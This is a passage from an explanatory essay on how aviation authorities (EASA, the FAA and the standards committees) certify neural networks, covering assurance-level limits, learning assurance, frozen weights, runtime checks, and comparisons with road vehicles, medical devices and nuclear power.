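| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Accepted |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Accepted |
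| E | None | No limit | None | Accepted |

Testing alone stops being practical between levels C and B. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in one year but would need a century to reach 30 million. This arithmetic fits where EASA drew the line, though EASA does not give it as its reason. Authorities also apply the limits to failures of whole systems, not to software on its own.

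The same function can have different levels on different aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause a loss of control. On an airliner, a loss of control could kill hundreds of people. A limit based on levels can therefore keep a network out of an airliner's flight controls and still allow a similar one to fly a small drone.

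### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers can't trace requirements to a network's weights, and the FAA points out that failure analysis is also harder. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the consequences, but a network's abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

EASA's substitute for these methods is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show two things. The first is that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The second is that the result meets its requirements, handles new inputs and tolerates disturbances. The evidence shifts from the code to the data, the training and the tests of the trained network.

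Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the aircraft's requirements to individual components and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V, and the two together make a W. For a network that reads runway signs, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers state which signs the network must read, from what distances, and in what weather and light.
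2. They collect and label images that cover those conditions, and keep some of the images out of training.
3. They train the network, test it on the images they kept back, and estimate how much worse it could do on new ones.
4. They freeze the weights and convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
5. They check that the converted network still behaves like the one they tested.
6. They install it and test the system and the aircraft in the usual way.

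The fifth step is easy to overlook. Developers train networks on powerful machines, but an aircraft's computer may have less memory and round numbers differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's approach, changing the aircraft's computer later requires a new analysis of which evidence is still valid.

Developers also record how they produced each version of the network, from the raw data to the final weights. Engineers can then trace some faults to the data. If the network misreads a sign in snow, for example, they can check whether its training images included snow. EASA also asks for data to be recorded while the system is in service, to monitor it and to help accident investigators.

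Learning assurance can show that the data cover every condition the engineers listed. If the engineers forgot to list signs partly hidden by a parked vehicle, both the training and the test images may leave them out. *Safety Nets* avoids this problem for a function with a complete table of right answers, but no such table exists for runway signs. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have shown that conventional assurance is workable up to level C for selected learned systems, including a sign classifier. They also cite a review of certification methods that concluded that no single method is enough at every level.

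### EASA's line between levels B and C

EASA excluded levels A and B because nobody has much experience of using its guidance in service, and because there are no accepted ways yet to meet several of the hardest objectives at those levels. It set a stricter limit for unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. EASA would initially accept this only at level D, partly because the mathematical bounds on performance with new inputs are even less mature for it. The 2024 paper did not cover reinforcement learning, which was used to train Chae and colleagues' braking network and the best planners on nuPlan.

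EASA also classifies learned systems by how much authority they have. Some only assist a person, some act while a person oversees them, and some act with remote supervision or none. This scale is separate from the assurance levels. For example, a network that estimates airspeed for the pilot's display takes no action, but a misleading airspeed can still lead to a crash.

The concept paper was non-binding guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

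The proposal keeps a limit on criticality. EASA told the trade publication Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that it was "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and would not permit continuous learning during operation in certified environments. Developers may collect data in service and train a new version on the ground, but they must introduce it through a controlled, documented change.

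On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). These additions widen the range of methods and uses but do not by themselves raise the permitted assurance level. EASA did not mention a change to its exclusion of assurance levels A and B in the announcement or in the policy summary it prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The exclusion is therefore best treated as still in place, although the final text could change it.

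In July 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that act on their own decisions, even under human oversight.

### A standard that stops at level C

DO-178C, the software standard that both authorities accept, has no method for learned components. Since 2019 a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a standard for them, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's members include manufacturers, universities and the authorities.

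The SAE International and EUROCAE committee limited the first issue of its standard to networks that developers train with supervised learning and then freeze. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its presentation to the FAA, explains that developers cannot use the standard if the result of their hazard assessment is above level C. This limit is meant to keep uncertainty about a new technology from endangering the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The limit therefore reflects a lack of consensus and does not prove that a network could never reach those levels.

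Ground systems in air traffic control have their own scale of four software assurance levels. The draft covers these systems up to level 2, the second strictest, while EASA's 2024 paper goes only as far as level 3. A developer could follow the standard at level 2 and still be unable to get EASA's approval.

The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

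### The cruise-altitude adviser

The first learned component used to test the American process was a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built it to replace a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computing. The company deliberately chose a modest function. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so a bad one would normally waste fuel or time, and the function is at level D.

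Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, its training data and methods, and the test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA did not relax its normal requirements for the network.

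Kyle Ford of Collins told a panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Working out that path with the FAA took more than a year. The case is good evidence that an authority and a manufacturer can agree on how to assess a small network. But for this function, an existing algorithm could supply the right answer for any input and a wrong answer does little harm, so the case is weak evidence about perception or flight control.

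### Evidence about the process or about the finished network

The FAA worries that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on the network that flies. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence. Applied to an altitude adviser, they might become these questions:

- **Precision:** How closely do the recommendations match those of the original algorithm?
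- **Behaviour:** What does the network recommend inside its operating domain, and what does it do outside it?
- **Expected error:** How large an error should a pilot expect on a new flight?
- **Confidence:** How much statistical support do the tests give to that estimate?
- **Sensitivity:** Could a one-knot change in the wind move the recommendation by 2,000 feet?
- **Data completeness:** Do the data cover every permitted combination of weight, wind and temperature?

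There is a good argument for the FAA's emphasis, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. Engineers can also examine the finished network very thoroughly, including with formal verification, when it has a few inputs and a known right answer.

Tests of the finished product leave more doubt about a network that interprets images, so evidence about its data and training is a useful supplement. For example, this evidence can show that developers collected no images at dusk, even if the network scores very well on test images with the same gap. The two emphases therefore suit different parts of a control system, and a manufacturer that wants to sell in both North America and Europe may have to satisfy both.

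The FAA already accepts components whose values a computer chose by optimisation. It describes ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, as using risk models developed through machine learning instead of rules people wrote for particular scenarios. This precedent supports letting a computer choose the values in a component that people can still examine, such as the ACAS Xu table.

### Frozen weights

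The authorities agree most closely about learning during operation. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It can assess each version of a fixed network before release. If the weights changed during a flight, the network in control would no longer be the one that was tested, so engineers would have to prove that the learning process could never make the network unsafe. The FAA gives "learning" AI a low priority and expects it to remain a research topic for years. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, in MAA (2025), likewise recommends fixed models for early uses.

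Freezing the weights also makes repairs slower, because every new version needs its own evidence. At the panel Evans reported on, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation suggested a compromise in which manufacturers could update trained models periodically without repeating the full certification. He said regulators and industry still had to define how this would work.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

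For example, the maker of a network that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. The maker could commit to releasing an update only if the network finds at least as many strokes as before in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. A similar plan for a driving system could require every updated version to stop for school buses in a fixed set of recorded and simulated encounters. But a doctor can often review a scan before acting on the result, while a car has to brake immediately, so a plan for a car would need to test much more than the behaviour the developers meant to change.

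### Whether a written check earns credit

Conventional aviation practice sometimes allows a lower assurance level for one component when an independent one protects against its failure. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside a learned constituent, its term for a network together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a network doesn't get a lower level simply because it is one part of a larger system. On that reading, a manufacturer that surrounded a learned controller in a critical function with a verified check and fallback would not thereby lower the level required of the network.

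The rule is open to interpretation when a check is completely outside the constituent. The MAA is more encouraging and notes that system design choices can reduce the criticality of a learned component. The FAA lists runtime checks as a subject for research, and asks why designers would use a secondary system only as a backup, instead of letting it control the aircraft all the time, if it can guarantee safe performance.

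The backup can usually do much less than the system it backs up. The F-16's ground-avoidance system, for example, can't complete a mission. The FAA's other questions are harder to answer, because engineers must show that the model used in the check is correct and how confident they are in the guarantee. The FAA is therefore asking for evidence that the assumptions of the Simplex proof hold.

If an aircraft depends on the check to prevent a catastrophe, the check itself needs level A. Under EASA's present limits, the check would then have to be hand-written, as would a fallback controller in the same position. An airliner therefore could not use a learned validation layer like Waymo's for this purpose.

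Durand told the panel that only three functions in Joby's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. All three involve perception, and "classical" methods handle everything else. Layers of hardware and software around the networks detect faults, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. Joby has a commercial interest in making its system sound easy to certify, but its use of machine learning is much more conservative than that of the driving companies, most of which also use networks for planning.

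### Road vehicles: a case for the whole system

Carmakers can put a learned planner on public roads without meeting anything like an aviation assurance level. In the United States, federal standards specify how a vehicle must perform, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rule on automatic emergency braking, for example, applies equally whether the system uses a formula or a neural network. NHTSA investigates defects after release, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's school-bus violations.

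The UN rules on automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, require more evidence in advance. A manufacturer must present a safety case, run a safety management system (an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company), and monitor its vehicles in service. These requirements are the same whether a network or hand-written code chooses the car's path, but the evidence differs. The safety case might contain a proof for a speed limit written in code, while a learned pedestrian detector would need an argument about data, test results and remaining errors, of the kind that ISO/PAS 8800 describes.

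A whole-system approach lets developers use whichever method produces the best driving. It also gives a regulator less reason to ask which component produced a good result, and a persuasive overall argument could hide a weak fallback. Monitoring in service can correct some mistakes, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

Cars and airliners differ for practical reasons. A car needs a network to recognise pedestrians, but replacing an airliner's hand-written control software with one would give up strong safety evidence for little gain.

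Nuclear power is closer to aviation. A 2024 assessment of gaps in the US nuclear regulator's framework reportedly favours physics-based models in safety-significant roles. That would make sense, because engineers have good equations for a reactor's heat and neutrons but almost no data from severe accidents. A network would have to learn about these from simulations, which depend on the same equations.

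### Whether the limit keeps out safer systems

The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body for manufacturers, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that learned systems should not face higher safety requirements than conventional ones with the same risk, and that authorities should assess the system rather than regulate the model. Its members would profit from easier approval, but the principle is reasonable, since a crash is just as bad for passengers whether learned weights or hand-written code caused it.

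Level A requires very strong evidence for hand-written software, and developers can't yet produce equivalent evidence for a large neural network. An authority that applied the same requirements to both would still reject the network. The disagreement is about whether other evidence, such as a long service record or a better overall accident rate, should count instead.

EASA acknowledges that some uses of AI bring safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. Suppose a certain kind of accident destroys ten airliners in every 100 million flights, and a learned system would prevent six of those accidents but cause one of another kind, also destroying an airliner. Installing the system would save five aircraft over those flights. A traditional assessment of the system's failures would count only the accident it causes.

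It is hard to show that a neural network would fail only once in 100 million flights. After 300,000 test flights without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, or 1,000 in 100 million. If the network only warns the pilot, who can look out of the window and dismiss a false alarm, most of those failures would be harmless and approval makes sense. If it moves the control surfaces directly, each failure could cause an accident. The argument for excluding networks is therefore strongest for low-level control, and much weaker for perception that gives the pilot an additional warning.

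EASA may be moving towards giving credit for safety benefits. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about Proposed Issue 03, describes a provision that could lower a system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. If the final text contains both this provision and the exclusion, some functions that would normally need level B could be open to networks at level C. The post also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. Running a system without acting on its output can provide evidence at little risk, but engineers won't see how the aircraft would have responded to its commands.

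The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants authorities to be more cautious. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. Pilots have an interest in protecting their jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling their products. The pilots' demand for transparency is reasonable where a readable alternative performs well, but less convincing where rejecting a black box would mean having no warning at all.

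A limit based only on assurance levels also treats a network with five numerical inputs the same as one that interprets camera images. The evidence for the small network can be far stronger, because engineers can write down its required outputs and check them. Besides the level, an authority could consider whether a complete specification exists and whether engineers can check the finished network against it. Small networks for low-level control or collision avoidance might then qualify for higher levels before any perception network does.

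EASA plans to revisit the limit after gaining experience, but more flying hours alone will not be enough to move large networks from level C to level A. If a level C image classifier ran for 10 million hours without a failure, that record would support only the claim that it fails no more than about once in 3.3 million hours, which is 300 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure on an airliner. Authorities will also need better methods of analysis or designs that contain the network's failures.
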